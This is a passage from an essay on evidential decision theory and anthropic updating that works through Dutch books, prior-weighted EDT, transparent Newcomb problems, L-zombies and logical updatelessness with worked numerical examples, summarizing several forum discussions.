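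### Replies to DiGiovanni

One commenter on DiGiovanni's post compares the situation to mixing purple paint. Red can go in before or after the blue, but it shouldn't go in both times. Likewise, Beauty's extra waking should be counted in either the probabilities or the payoffs, but not both.

DiGiovanni answers that SIA and EDT serve different purposes, since SIA is about belief and EDT is about choice. He also rejects the example's assumption that the goal is ex ante success. The commenter replies that correct odds are the ones that systematically lead to winning. He adds that having to change beliefs to fit a decision theory is a sign that the updating rule, the theory or both are wrong. As for the failures of agents that don't update, he thinks one theory's flaws don't justify adding more flaws to another.

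The paint example explains the arithmetic well but cannot settle the dispute, because "winning" could mean either the total over many statements or the average over the copies with a given reading. DiGiovanni's agent cares about the average because it already has a reading.

Another commenter argues that an agent that expects its future selves to act against its present wishes should, if it can, turn itself into an updateless agent. In the long run, most agents would then descend from ones that had done so. The commenter finds it strange that updating could be philosophically correct if almost nobody does it. DiGiovanni replies that those agents' predecessors committed them to being updateless, whereas he has no such predecessors. If he modified himself today, he would lock in the prior he has today, which already includes everything he has learned.

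The commenter then asks why today's prior should be the one that counts. A person who became updateless could decide that they would have made the same resolution at 15, had they known about it, and adopt the prior they had then. DiGiovanni sees no error to correct, because a hypothetical earlier planner's view is not his own. A third participant asks whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have such power over them. These exchanges show that the ex ante standpoint needs a date. In the calculator bet, the obvious date is just before the reading, but ordinary decisions often have no obvious date.

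### Which premise to give up

In Conitzer's case, the following four claims cannot all be true if White and Black care equally about the joint account.

| Claim | Who rejects it | What White does on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| White should choose by her updated belief, 2/3, that both are awake | Christiano | Refuses, because the policy is worth −3 by the prior |
| White should choose the act that would be the best news | Conitzer | Refuses, because her own ticket is worth −2 |
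| White's choice is evidence of Black's | Anyone who limits the link to agents with identical evidence | Refuses, for the same −2 |
| Rational agents never accept fair bets that together guarantee a loss | DiGiovanni | Buys, unless she bound herself on Sunday |

Limiting the link is the least promising of the four. It works for White, but in the original calculator bet all the bettors have the same reading, so the agent still accepts 9,801 to 1. Conitzer's choice solves both cases, but it requires giving up EDT, at least for decisions that are evidence about similar decisions. An agent that did so would also lose EDT's reason for cooperating with an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma.

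Christiano and DiGiovanni both want to keep EDT and the link, but they disagree about whether an agent that has seen its evidence should still care how its policy looked beforehand. DiGiovanni admits that he can't call someone wrong for taking ex ante success as a basic principle of choice. But he argues that a Dutch book adds little to the case for that principle, because only someone who already accepts it will think that Monday's decision should be judged together with Sunday's.

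## Weighing outcomes by the prior instead

Christiano's repair keeps the sum over copies, but the agent weighs possible worlds by the probabilities they had before it read its calculator, instead of conditioning on the reading. It uses the reading only to work out whose choices are correlated with its own.

Finnveden, in *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform*, states this rule with the example of an agent that sees a blue sky. The agent shouldn't strike out the worlds without blue skies. It should ask, from the standpoint of its prior, how things would go if agents like it who have seen a blue sky acted in a given way. For an act A and possible worlds w₁ to wₙ, the value of A is

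V(A) = P(w₁) · U(w₁, A) + … + P(wₙ) · U(wₙ, A),

where P is the prior probability of a world and U(w, A) is the utility of that world if everyone in it with the agent's observation does A. We can call this prior-weighted EDT.

In the calculator bet, accepting is worth 0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 0.01N × L dollars. This is zero when L is 99, whatever N is, so a million copies break even at the same 99 to 1 odds as a single agent with no copies.

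The other factors that changed the updating agent's odds no longer matter either. If some faults affect every calculator at once, the expected number of bettors is still 0.99N or 0.01N. If copies with the opposite reading have their own bet, their expected winnings also reach zero at 99 to 1, so it makes no difference how closely their choices are linked to the agent's. The same is true of distant copies that bet on other statements.

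Others had reached much the same view before Christiano. In an ending added in 2015, *Anthropics without Reference Classes* recommends thinking of oneself as the collection of all one's copies and using prior probabilities that don't depend on which observer one is.

### How the agent still learns

An agent that never moves its probability for X from 50% seems to be ignoring its calculator. But it does respond to the reading. It accepts 98 to 1 on X when the display shows "X is true", and without a reading it would accept nothing worse than even odds. If each copy consults two independent calculators and both show "true", the expected numbers of bettors are 0.9801N and 0.0001N, so the agent accepts up to 9,801 to 1, the right odds for two calculators. (An agent that conditioned on both readings and then summed over its copies would accept about 96 million to 1.)

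The agent will also pay for information. Suppose the bet wins $1 or loses $50. Without a calculator, no copy should take it. With one, the policy of betting only when the calculator shows "true" is worth 0.5 × 0.99 × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01 × $50, or 24.5 cents per copy, so the agent would pay up to that much for each calculator.

The prior probability that X is true and the display shows "true" is 0.495, and the prior probability that X is false and the display shows "true" is 0.005. Conditioning divides both by 0.5, the probability of the reading, to give 0.99 and 0.01. Dividing both sides of a comparison by the same number doesn't change which is larger, so with a single agent, weighing by the prior leads to the same act as conditioning. This holds whenever the agent's choice after one reading makes no difference to what happens after another.

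Christiano therefore thinks that updating describes what EDT does and is not a step to carry out beforehand. An onlooker who watched the agent accept 98 to 1 and refuse 100 to 1 could fairly summarize its betting by saying that it had become 99% sure of X, but the agent never used that figure in its calculation. Similarly, he thinks that talk of causes is a useful way to describe what a good decision-maker does, and that intuitions about causes and updating are how its reasoning feels from the inside.

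### Do the arguments for conditioning concern only bets?

Christiano argues for dropping the update because he thinks the arguments for it constrain only bets and expectations. He recognises two kinds of argument, those based on counting the observers across possible worlds who would have made a given observation and those based on Dutch books. He thinks neither kind establishes what an impartial agent should put into a sum over everybody's winnings.

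Another kind of argument compares credences by their accuracy and doesn't involve bets. Suppose we penalise each copy by the squared difference between its credence in X and the truth, counted as 1 if X is true and 0 if X is false. Over many statements, the copies that read "true" and move to 99% have an average penalty of 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9801 = 0.0099. If they had stayed at 50%, it would have been 0.25. No credence gives a lower average penalty than 99%.

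But this average is over copies, so it gives the case in which X is true 99 times the weight of the case in which X is false. If we instead score each statement once, however many copies share the opinion, a credence of 99% has an average penalty of 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.9801 = 0.4901, and 50% does better. The accuracy argument therefore depends on the same choice about counting as the bets do. To this extent, Christiano is right that the case for conditioning is made from the standpoint of an individual observer.

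The update may still be correct. A copy that wonders whether its own display is right has good reason to take the standpoint of an individual observer. If it worked out X by hand, it should expect to find that X is true. DiGiovanni's objection that a person's generosity should not affect their opinion about quadratic residues also still stands.

The repair doesn't need Christiano's premise. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* observes that if an agent follows updateless EDT, it doesn't matter which rule shapes its beliefs. A copy can be 99% sure of X, say so when asked, and still give each possibility a weight of one half when it decides whether to bet. We then need to explain why a belief that is reasonable in every other way should have no part in the decision.

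### The same odds from the minimal reference class

A commenter on Christiano's post noticed another way to get these odds. An agent can follow ordinary EDT and form its beliefs by SSA with the minimal reference class, which leaves X at 50% in a very large universe.

The agreement is exact even when there are few copies. The minimal rule multiplies the prior probability of X by the probability that somebody reads "true" if X is true. The agent then multiplies by the expected number of bettors, given that there is at least one. But

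P(somebody has the reading) × E(number who have it, given that somebody does) = E(number who have it),

because the cases in which nobody has the reading add nothing to the average. The product is 0.99N if X is true and 0.01N if X is false, which are the numbers that prior-weighted EDT uses.

| Number of copies | Probability of X under the minimal rule | Expected bettors if X is true | Expected bettors if X is false | Break-even odds |
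|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1 | 1 | 99 to 1 |
| 2 | 98.0% | 1.98 | 1.01 | 99 to 1 |
| 10 | 91.3% | 9.9 | 1.05 | 99 to 1 |
| 100 | 61.2% | 99 | 1.58 | 99 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 990 | 10.0 | 99 to 1 |

(Both columns of bettors assume that there is at least one.)

As the number of copies grows, the agent's belief in X falls from 99% to 50%, and the number of bettors offsets this drop. Oddly, learning of distant copies makes the agent less confident in a calculator. Prior-weighted EDT gives the same bets without this loss of confidence.

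Christiano suggested in reply that "exclude the worlds where I don't exist" should probably mean "exclude the worlds where my decision has no effect". Excluding those worlds never changes a choice, because they contribute the same amount to every option. The commenter agreed and concluded that it is simpler to leave the step out. He later found a stronger reason in Conitzer's Dutch book, which works against agents that use the minimal class.

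*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* similarly pairs EDT with a belief system called generalized double halving, and treats the result as an alternative to choosing the best policy ex ante. The two approaches can lead to different actions when an agent considers one observation at a time. Suppose each copy can press a button. If the copies that read "true" and the copies that read "false" all press, every copy gains $1, but if only one group presses, each copy in that group loses $1. If each group takes it as fixed that the other will not press, neither presses, even though everyone would gain if both did. Using the prior doesn't fix this; the agent would have to choose a whole policy at once.

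### A case that looks the same

A commenter on Finnveden's post thinks the updating agent bets correctly, and offers a case he considers parallel. One agent consults the 99% reliable calculator. Someone makes N clones of the agent with a probability of 99% if the reading is right and 1% if it is wrong. The display shows "X is true". The commenter thinks the agent should bet at roughly 9,999 to 1, because it has learned both that X is probably true and that it probably has many clones.

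He is right about the clones, apart from a small rounding. When N is large, the expected number of bettors is about 0.99 × 0.99N if X is true and 0.01 × 0.01N if X is false, so prior-weighted EDT also accepts 9,801 to 1. But two separate chance events favour X in this case, the calculator's reading and the cloning, while Christiano's case has only one. If X is false, the lone agent will very probably never see "true", whereas somebody in a large universe almost certainly will. Accepting long odds makes money on average in the clone case but loses money on average in the calculator case.

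The commenter adds that using the minimal reference class is not the same as choosing by one's prior. This is true in his example, where the minimal rule raises the probability of X to 99% because only one agent reads the calculator. But it doesn't support the 9,801 to 1 figure in a large universe, where the rule leaves the probability of X at 50%.

### Where the two rules part

The two rules can disagree when an agent's choice affects what happens in a world where nobody has the agent's evidence. The usual example is a variant of Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein describe the standard version in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both that box and a second one that holds $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent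 to take both. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there.

In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor fills the large box if she expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on finding the large box full. Suppose she is right 99% of the time, only one agent ever plays, and it sees the million.

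Under the minimal rule, the agent discards the worlds in which the large box is empty, because nobody in them sees what the agent sees. In the remaining worlds, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000, so the agent takes both. An agent that conditions in the ordinary way also takes both.

A prior-weighted agent still counts the worlds with an empty box, even after it sees a full one. If agents who see a full box would take only that one, the expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. The second term covers cases in which the predictor errs and the agent settles for the $1,000. If they would take both, the expected winnings are 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So the agent takes only the full box, even though it can see the $1,000 in the other.

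Now suppose a vast number of copies play, and their predictors err independently. Somebody finds a full box whichever policy the copies follow, so the minimal rule excludes nothing. An impartial agent that uses the rule also counts the copies who find an empty box, and so takes one box. Its decision therefore depends on the size of the universe, which seems irrelevant to whether it should pick up the $1,000.

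The rules also give different answers when the agent is selfish. In the case of the ten people and the red jackets, a selfish woman who uses the minimal rule accepts a bad bet. If she weighs outcomes by her prior instead, she judges the bet as a policy and refuses it.

### Whose money counts

Christiano suspects that the disagreement about transparent boxes is about values. He imagines an agent split into two copies, A and B, who will live in separate but otherwise identical worlds. Each has a button. If A presses, A loses $1 and B gains $2, but if B presses, nothing happens.

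If neither copy knows which one it is, every form of EDT recommends pressing. A copy has a 50% chance of being the one who pays and a 50% chance of being the one who receives, so it expects to gain 50 cents.

Once each copy sees its letter, B's choice has no consequences. A knows that pressing will cost it $1 and benefit only B, so A's choice depends on whether it cares about B. A normally selfish agent cares only about the copy that has seen what it has seen, so it doesn't press. An updateless agent still cares about both copies, so it presses. If both copies want to maximize total happiness, they have no conflict, and A presses regardless of what it has seen.

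On this account, an agent might want to make itself updateless before the split because its copies can gain from it, just as any two people can gain by promising to value each other's welfare. Two copies are unusually well placed to make such a promise because they start out identical, so it is obvious what a fair agreement would be.

In a comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, one participant likewise wonders whether updating is correct for people with indexical values (values that favour whoever one happens to be). The question would then be whether one should have such values, and he can imagine philosophers eventually deciding it either way.

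The case is harder when only one of A and B exists. Someone might flip a coin to decide which of them to create, and give B $2 only if A would have pressed. If A is created, it knows that pressing costs it a real dollar for the sake of someone who doesn't exist. Christiano agrees that this feels wrong, but attributes the problem to the word "exist". If B's money depends on what A decides, something in B's world must determine that decision, so it is unclear in what sense A doesn't exist there.

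*Notes on "Can you control the past"* makes this idea more precise by separating a person from her decision algorithm. A predictor may be unable to foresee what someone will draw on a sheet of paper, because that depends on her passing thoughts and the wind on her face, but may easily foresee whether she will take one box. To do this, the predictor runs the part of her that makes this decision without running the whole person.

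The commenter who found the equivalence lays out the options with two questions. Would you help a recent copy of yourself that has had one different experience? Would you help a version of yourself that, on a naive view, doesn't exist? He thinks it is reasonable to answer yes to both, and that a selfish agent could perhaps answer no to both. EDT with the minimal class amounts to answering yes to the first and no to the second. He suspects that this combination rests on a confusion about existence, and that the opposite combination rests on a confusion about personal identity.

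Intermediate answers are possible. In the coin toss, an updateless agent pays $100 on tails because it would have received $10,000 on heads. If the prize were only $101, a fully updateless agent would still pay, because the policy's expected value is 50 cents. An agent that valued a dollar in the unrealised world at 90 cents would refuse, but it would pay if the prize were $10,000.

### Updating as indifference

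We can also reverse Christiano's idea and describe the updating agent as one that weighs worlds by the prior but doesn't care what happens in worlds where no observer has its experience. If we set the utility of those worlds to zero and keep the probabilities the same, the agent makes the same choices as it would by conditioning, as long as its choice doesn't affect the probability that it exists.

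When the agent's existence does depend on its choice, adding a constant to every utility can change what the proposal recommends. It shouldn't, since only differences in utility matter. Suppose a predictor creates an agent only if she expects it to press a button, and the world is worth 5 with the agent in it and 10 without. The indifferent agent treats the world without it as worth zero, so it presses. Subtracting 8 from both utilities makes them −3 and 2. The agent again replaces the second with zero, so now it doesn't press.

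Another case counts against conditioning under either description. A man wakes in the year 2100, and a reliable predictor hands him a button that costs $1 to press. She explains that she gives him the button only if humanity is flourishing and she expected him to press it, or if humanity has died out and she expected him not to. Otherwise, she would have woken him without a button. If he presses, he can be almost certain that humanity is flourishing, and by the updating evidential calculation this news is worth far more than a dollar.

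But the man's choice has no effect on whether humanity flourishes. By the prior, flourishing is equally likely whichever policy he follows, and the policy of pressing costs him a dollar in some of the worlds. Prior-weighted EDT therefore recommends not pressing the button. This is a considerable point in favour of the repair, because unrepaired EDT goes wrong in this case even without copies or a sum over other people's winnings.

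### Observers who are never run

The obvious drawback of the repair is that an agent must sometimes act for the benefit of worlds it has apparently ruled out. In the transparent boxes problem, an agent that would take both boxes will usually face an empty one. When it does, the version of the agent that sees a million dollars is a possible chain of reasoning that nobody carries out in full, although the predictor may know how it would end.

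Some writers call such a possible mind an L-zombie, short for "logical philosophical zombie". It is a program that would compute a person's thoughts, including "I think, therefore I am", if anybody ran it. Nobody does, so it experiences nothing. An agent that weighs outcomes by its prior has to choose as though it might be an L-zombie.

This attitude would be absurd if applied to belief. There are vastly more possible minds than a small universe could run, so someone who refused to treat her own experience as evidence that she exists would have to conclude that she almost certainly doesn't exist.

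One solution is to let every such mind conclude that it exists. The minds that somebody runs will be right, and the rest, the L-zombies, have no experiences in which to be wrong. This rule does harm only when a predictor acts on what an L-zombie would decide, and the agent can use the prior for those decisions. So here too it is better for the agent to base its beliefs on its experience but make its choices using the weights it had before.

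*Operationalizing FDT*, a March 2026 post that tries to make functional decision theory precise, adopts the same patch under the name "L-zombie anthropics". Under this patch, the agent never updates on observations, and wagers take the place of updates so that ordinary behaviour mostly stays the same. But the post calls the patch philosophically suspicious, mentions further strange consequences, and attributes a lot of trouble to its conflict with updating.

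A commenter on the post asks what those consequences are and why giving up updating is unfortunate. As he understands it, probability is a simplification that loses some information anyway, and not updating easily solves the double counting. Another commenter questions the post's method because it requires a decision theory to give the right answer for the right reason, but then judges theories by whether their answers in particular cases seem right.

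That criticism also applies to the calculator bet, since the case against 9,801 to 1 began with an intuition. A critic in Finnveden's thread adds that nobody has direct experience of many copies of a person acting together, so intuitions about such worlds deserve little trust. But the average losses don't depend on those intuitions, and the marble version involves only twenty ordinary people.

### Finding a prior to use

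Finnveden, who is sympathetic to EDT, raises a more practical difficulty. He regards the updating agent's bets as avoidable accounting errors, but he cannot follow the advice to keep to his prior because he doesn't have one. He can give a probability for a claim after a minute's thought, but a complete set of such answers would be full of contradictions, and EDT may look much worse when it starts from a contradictory prior. He says he has a better sense of what he currently believes than of what his prior is.

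Choosing a prior is hardly a problem in the calculator bet, because the story supplies the 50%. It is more of a problem for an agent that has to weigh worlds very unlike its own. Under prior-weighted EDT, a mistake in a world's weight is permanent, so the agent can't rely on the common hope that enough evidence will correct a poor prior. Evidence changes which agents' choices correlate with one's own, but it never reduces the weight of a world in which those choices have effects.

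One commenter in the thread replies that an agent should act on its best estimate of what an ideal reasoner, starting from the right prior, would advise. The commenter admits that how to form this estimate is very unclear, but points out that estimating the views of an ideal agent that does update is no easier. Another participant would accept the uncertainty, follow ordinary rules of thumb for now, and leave the prior for much later reflection. Finnveden answers that more time to think doesn't solve the puzzle of how to build a prior by reasoning if reasoning itself changes one's beliefs.

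The same participant later suggests keeping the updates and relying on correlation with distant bets on other questions to bring the odds back down. Finnveden grants that this may usually work but finds it unsatisfying, because the updating agent would still count its evidence twice if a decision were important and widespread enough.

*Operationalizing FDT* forbids updating on a calculator's display but allows some updating on logical arguments, so an agent that works through a sum in its head may treat the result differently from one that reads it off a screen. The post calls this boundary between observation and argument "arbitrary and ugly".

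## Proofs in place of calculator readings

An agent that stops updating on its calculator might still hope to learn from its own reasoning. A valid proof is valid for everyone who follows it, unlike a calculator, which can work in one place and fail in another. In the thread under Christiano's post, Finnveden took Conitzer's Dutch book to mean that one shouldn't combine EDT with any updating on observations, but he was unsure whether the same goes for logical updates, which are changes of mind that come from working something out.

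A longer comment on *EDT with updating double counts* argues that much the same problem arises with proofs. Its author simplified the example in April 2026 and added a Dutch book in May.

### Two statements, two provers

Y1 and Y2 are mathematical statements. The agent gives each a probability of 50% and treats them as independent. X is the statement that both are true, so its initial probability is 25%. Half the copies try to prove Y1 and the other half try to prove Y2, because no copy has time to work on both. Every copy that works on a true statement finds a proof.

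For a copy that proves Y1, X now depends only on whether Y2 is true, so the copy gives X a probability of 50%. If it cared only about its own money, it would bet on X at even odds. But suppose it is impartial and thinks the copies that prove Y2 will decide as it does, because their position mirrors its own. To keep the numbers small, take one copy from each half.

- If X is true, both copies have found a proof. Both bet and both win.
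- If X is false, Y2 must be false, because the agent has proved Y1. The other copy has found no proof, so only the agent bets and loses.

For a bet that wins $1 or loses L, the updated value of accepting is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × L, which is zero when L is 2. The agent therefore accepts odds of up to 2 to 1.

Before either copy starts work, there are four equally likely cases.

| Case | Prior probability | Copies that find a proof | Total if they bet at 2 to 1 |
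|---|---|---|---|
| Both statements true | 1/4 | Both | +$2 |
| Only Y1 true | 1/4 | The first | −$2 |
| Only Y2 true | 1/4 | The second | −$2 |
| Neither true | 1/4 | Nobody | $0 |

Across the four cases, the policy wins two bets and loses two, so it breaks even at odds of 1 to 1. At 2 to 1, it loses an average of 50 cents per pair of copies.

The copy that has proved Y1 considers only the first two rows, which average to zero. It has ruled out the third row, where the other copy loses $2, but it still counts the other copy's dollar in the first row. The copy that has proved Y2 makes the same mistake about the first copy. Each counts the other's wins but not the other's losses, as Conitzer's two Beauties do.

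In the calculator bet, the bad odds depend on faults that affect only some of the copies. In this example, every proof is valid, and the copies end up with different evidence only because they worked on different things. If they had all worked on Y1, either all or none of them would have found a proof, and the updating agent would have broken even at 1 to 1.

The break-even odds also depend on the link between the two groups. Let c be the amount by which one copy's acceptance raises the probability that the other accepts, given that both have proofs. The updated value of accepting is then 0.5 × (1 + c) − 0.5 × L, so the break-even odds are 1 + c to 1. Weighing the cases by their prior probabilities instead gives 0.25 × (1 + c) × (1 − L), so the break-even odds are 1 to 1 however strong the link is.

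### The Dutch book

In the May 2026 version, a bookmaker makes one offer before the agent starts its proof and a second only if the proof succeeds. The payoffs for each copy are as follows.

| | X is true | Only the agent's own statement is true | The agent's own statement is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the proof | −$1.00 | +$1.10 | $0 |
| After the proof | +$0.70 | −$1.20 | No offer |
| Total | −$0.30 | −$0.10 | $0 |

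The first bet has an expected value of 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.25 × $1.00 = $0.025, so the agent takes it. After the proof, X is 50% likely. An agent that counted only its own money would value the second bet at 0.5 × $0.70 − 0.5 × $1.20 = −$0.25 and refuse it. The evidential agent expects two winners if X is true, so it values the bet at 0.5 × $1.40 − 0.5 × $1.20 = $0.10 and accepts.

This isn't yet a sure loss, because a copy whose statement is false neither wins nor loses anything. The bookmaker can easily fix that by making the first bet also cost one cent when the agent's own statement is false. The bet is still worth two cents in advance, but now every copy loses money in every case.

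Anyone who accepts DiGiovanni's defence of updating on the calculator's reading can also accept it for the proof, but will then face the same kind of losses.

### Which agents count as linked

A reply in the thread points out that this Dutch book is almost the same as Conitzer's. Waking in the white room corresponds to proving Y1, and waking in the black room to proving Y2. The main difference is that both Beauties wake with probability 1/2, whereas both statements are true with probability only 1/4, so the bookmaker must adjust the stakes. Both arguments need a link between agents whose information is different but "symmetric", the word used in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*.

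The reply concludes that it makes no difference whether the evidence is logical or empirical. To show this, it replaces Y1 with a claim about the Hubble constant, which measures how fast the universe is expanding, and Y2 with a claim about the density of ordinary matter. Both quantities are the same for every copy, and the two claims are independent under the agent's prior. Half the copies run a decisive experiment on the first claim and half on the second. All the sums come out as before, even though the evidence now comes from experiments instead of proofs.

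According to the reply, it matters which other agents the agent thinks it is correlated with. If a prover of Y1 thinks that its choice is evidence only about other provers of Y1, it bets at 1 to 1. So correlation with a wider group of agents, which fixed the two-sided calculator bet, causes the problem with proofs. An agent therefore can't avoid both problems by always assuming a narrow correlation or always assuming a wide one.

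The reply seems right that the logical character of the evidence doesn't affect the arithmetic. But proofs and readings could still differ in how dangerous they are in practice, and the example's author thinks they do.

### Why the case against proofs is weaker

The author finds the argument against logical updates weaker than the one against empirical updates, for two reasons. One is that, as far as the author can tell, the "buy and copy" plan has no counterpart for proofs. Committing to that plan makes the agent more likely to be one of the copies, but proving Y1 does not.

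The other reason is that the example needs an unusual arrangement. The agent has to bet on a combination of statements, prove one part of it, and think its choice is linked to those of agents who proved a different part. Unreliable evidence about a mathematical fact is much more common, since any fallible calculator supplies it.

The link also depends on how likely Y1 and Y2 are. It is plausible when they are equally likely, because swapping their names turns one copy's reasoning into the other's. Suppose instead that Y1 starts at 50% and Y2 at 10%. A copy that proves Y1 then gives X a probability of 10%, while a copy that proves Y2 gives it 50%. They have no reason to accept the same odds, so one copy's acceptance is weaker evidence of the other's.

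The error is also smaller. If both statements have a prior probability of q, the best policy breaks even at odds of q / (1 − q) and the updating agent at exactly twice that, whereas the calculator agent's odds are 99 times too long.

A different arrangement can make the error from proofs just as large, however. Suppose X has a prior probability of 50%. If X is true, a hundred smaller results are all true, and if X is false, exactly one of them is, and the agent has no idea which. A hundredth of the copies work on each result. Proving a result correctly raises the odds on X from 1:1 to 100:1. But if X is true, every copy has a proof, and if X is false, only a hundredth of them do. An agent that updates and then counts all the provers as linked accepts odds of 10,000 to 1, while the best policy breaks even at 100 to 1.

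Real mathematics rarely has this structure, and the people proving a hundred different results would have to reason alike. So the author's judgement about how often the problem arises looks sound, but proof itself doesn't limit how large the problem can be.

### Answering for a different display

Vladimir Nesov's 2011 case, "Counterfactual Calculation", concerns how widely a piece of mathematical knowledge applies. An agent taking a test must say whether Q, a complicated formula, is even or odd. The agent has no reason to favour either answer, so it uses a calculator that is right 99% of the time. The display shows "even", and the agent becomes 99% sure that Q is even.

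Omega, the perfectly trustworthy being who appears in many of these puzzles, now describes a counterfactual situation in which the agent typed in the same formula and the display showed "odd". The agent must choose whether Omega writes "even" or "odd" on the test sheet in that situation.

A simple argument supports "even". Q is a mathematical formula, so it can't be even in one possible world and odd in another. The agent is 99% sure that Q is even, and concludes that the calculator in the counterfactual situation is probably the faulty one.

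The updateless answer is "odd". Before anyone uses a calculator, Q is equally likely to be even or odd. The probability that Q is odd and the display shows "odd" is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, while the probability that Q is even and the display shows "odd" is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. A policy of writing "odd" wherever the display shows "odd" is therefore right 99 times out of 100.

The case is easier to assess if the other situation is real. Suppose there are a thousand copies, each with a calculator, and exactly ten of the calculators are faulty. The copies that read "even" choose what goes on the sheets of those that read "odd". Over 100 questions, half of them with even answers, there are 50,000 such sheets. Writing "odd" on them gets 49,500 right, while writing "even" gets 500 right.

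After updating on its own display, an impartial agent is 99% sure that Q is even, in which case ten sheets are at stake, and 1% sure that Q is odd, in which case 990 are. If it then counts the sheets, writing "even" gets 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 right on average, and writing "odd" gets 0.01 × 990 = 9.9. The agent is therefore indifferent between a policy that is nearly always right and one that is nearly always wrong. The reading and the count cancel because they favor opposite answers, whereas in the calculator bet they favor the same answer and make the agent far too confident.

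Several readers of Nesov's post objected that he hadn't said how the counterfactual comes about. If Omega only changes what the display shows, the display carries no information about Q, and the agent should stick with "even". If Omega instead considers every situation in which the calculator itself produces "odd", as Nesov intended, the updateless calculation applies.

#### From a calculator to a proof

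A variant from the same discussion replaces the agent's calculator with a method that is wrong only once in a trillion times, such as a carefully checked proof, and this method shows that Q is even. In the counterfactual situation, the agent has only an old calculator that is wrong one time in ten, and it shows "odd". The updateless verdict for that situation is still "odd", because the prior weights are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for an odd Q and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for an even one. The agent therefore has to answer for the counterfactual situation using the bad calculator's result instead of its own proof.

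On this view, an agent should use a proof to decide how to act only in the situation where it found the proof. This is reasonable for a reading from a faulty device, but much stranger for a proof. If Q is even, a world in which Q is odd is contradictory, yet the updateless agent gives such worlds nine tenths of the weight.

The verdict also depends on how Omega gets its instruction when no copy sees "even". This didn't matter with the first calculator, because among a thousand copies with 99% calculators, somebody reads "even" whether or not Q is even, and that copy can give Omega the instruction. With the trillion-to-one method, practically nobody finds a proof of "even" if Q is odd, so Omega has to work out what the agent would have said after finding a proof that doesn't exist.

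If Omega instead obeys only instructions that some copy really gives, the best policy becomes writing "even". With a thousand copies, the chance that any of them finds a false proof of "even" is about one in a billion. The weight for an odd Q therefore falls from 0.45 to about 0.45 billionths, while the weight for an even Q stays at 0.05. So a good proof does apply to other situations, provided the agent's choice has no effects in worlds where the proof would have to be wrong.

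### Where thinking ends and observing begins

Prior-weighted EDT handles both of the bets in this section that involve proofs. But one commenter on Christiano's post asks whether someone who gives up updating can still change their credences when they learn more mathematics or think of a new hypothesis.

Under the patch in *Operationalizing FDT*, an agent can still change its mathematical beliefs somewhat in response to arguments, but not observations. Arguments and observations are hard to separate. An agent can multiply two numbers in its head, on paper, on an abacus or on a calculator. It can remember that it proved a theorem last year, or find the proof in its own notebook. All of these rely on physical processes that could have gone wrong, including those in its brain.

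The line also fails to separate harmful updates from harmless ones. Suppose the copies work out X in their heads, and one in a hundred, at random, gets the wrong answer. Then 99% of the copies conclude that X is true if it is true, and 1% do if it is false, the same rates as with the calculators. An impartial evidential agent that updates on its mental arithmetic will accept odds of 9,801 to 1, just as if it had read a calculator's display. As with calculators, greater reliability increases the excess.

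Suppose every copy goes through the same proof and none can make a mistake. If X is false, no copy finds a proof, so none bets. Updating on the proof therefore leads to the same choice as weighing by the prior. The same would be true if every copy consulted a perfect calculator.

It would therefore be better to draw the line between evidence that all the linked agents share and evidence that only some of them have. This fits the thread's reply about correlated agents and explains why the two-statement example goes wrong even though its proofs are flawless. But this distinction would be hard to apply, because an agent in the middle of an argument can't easily tell which of its distant copies have followed the same argument, which have stopped halfway, and which have made a mistake.

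### An agent that never learns mathematics

The simplest way to avoid treating proofs differently from calculator readings is to stop updating on proofs as well. An agent that does this is logically updateless, meaning that it chooses a policy using the beliefs it had before it worked through the mathematics.

Ideally, such an agent would still respond to its proofs as prior-weighted EDT responds to a calculator, by asking how things would go if every agent with this proof bet on X. But answering that takes mathematics. Even in the calculator bet, the agent has to calculate that 0.5 × 0.99 − 0.5 × 0.01 × 98 is positive. If it treats the result of this sum as another reading it mustn't update on, it has to evaluate the policy "accept whenever the sum comes out positive". That takes a further calculation, and the same question arises about its result.

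Only an agent with unlimited computing power could have every such connection in its prior from the start. If a bounded agent's prior is poor at predicting what follows from what, the agent has no good grounds for believing that a policy will have the results it wants, and only further reasoning could provide them. It must therefore learn some mathematics before it chooses a policy, but it is hard to say how much.

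*Operationalizing FDT* mentions, for another purpose, one way to pick out an earlier state of ignorance. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them as it runs. An agent built around one could go back to the probabilities it had at an earlier step. But this leaves the question of which step to use. At a very early step the agent knows too little to evaluate a policy, and by a late one it may already have settled X.

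#### Paying on a digit of π

In the earlier case, a predictor asks for $100 on tails and may pay $10,000 on heads. The standard test for logical updatelessness replaces her coin with a distant digit of π. An even digit counts as tails, and the digit is even. Paying was a good policy while the agent didn't know the digit was even. Once the agent has computed the digit for itself, it knows that no consistent world includes the $10,000 payment.

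The predictor's job is harder here than it was with the coin. She could find out what the agent would do on tails by running its decision procedure with a different observation, without creating a contradiction. But if she tells an agent that the digit is even when it is odd, the agent may check by computing the digit. She would then have to alter that computation so that it also came out even, and nobody has a general way to decide which parts of an agent's thinking she should alter.

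One suggestion is to treat recognizing a mathematical fact as another experience. An agent that has computed the digit might have made a mistake, so it can suppose that it is the deluded version of itself inside the predictor's model and that the digit is really odd. It could then pay without treating a contradictory world as possible. Critics answer that this replaces the mathematical supposition with a malfunctioning agent, whose behavior may be poor evidence of how a sound agent would behave. The suggestion also gets weaker as the agent gets better at checking its work.

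According to *Operationalizing FDT*, agents following EDT, CDT or the post's own version of FDT don't pay in this case by default. To pay, they must separately commit to acting as a less informed version of themselves would have wished.

#### A proof that works like a threat

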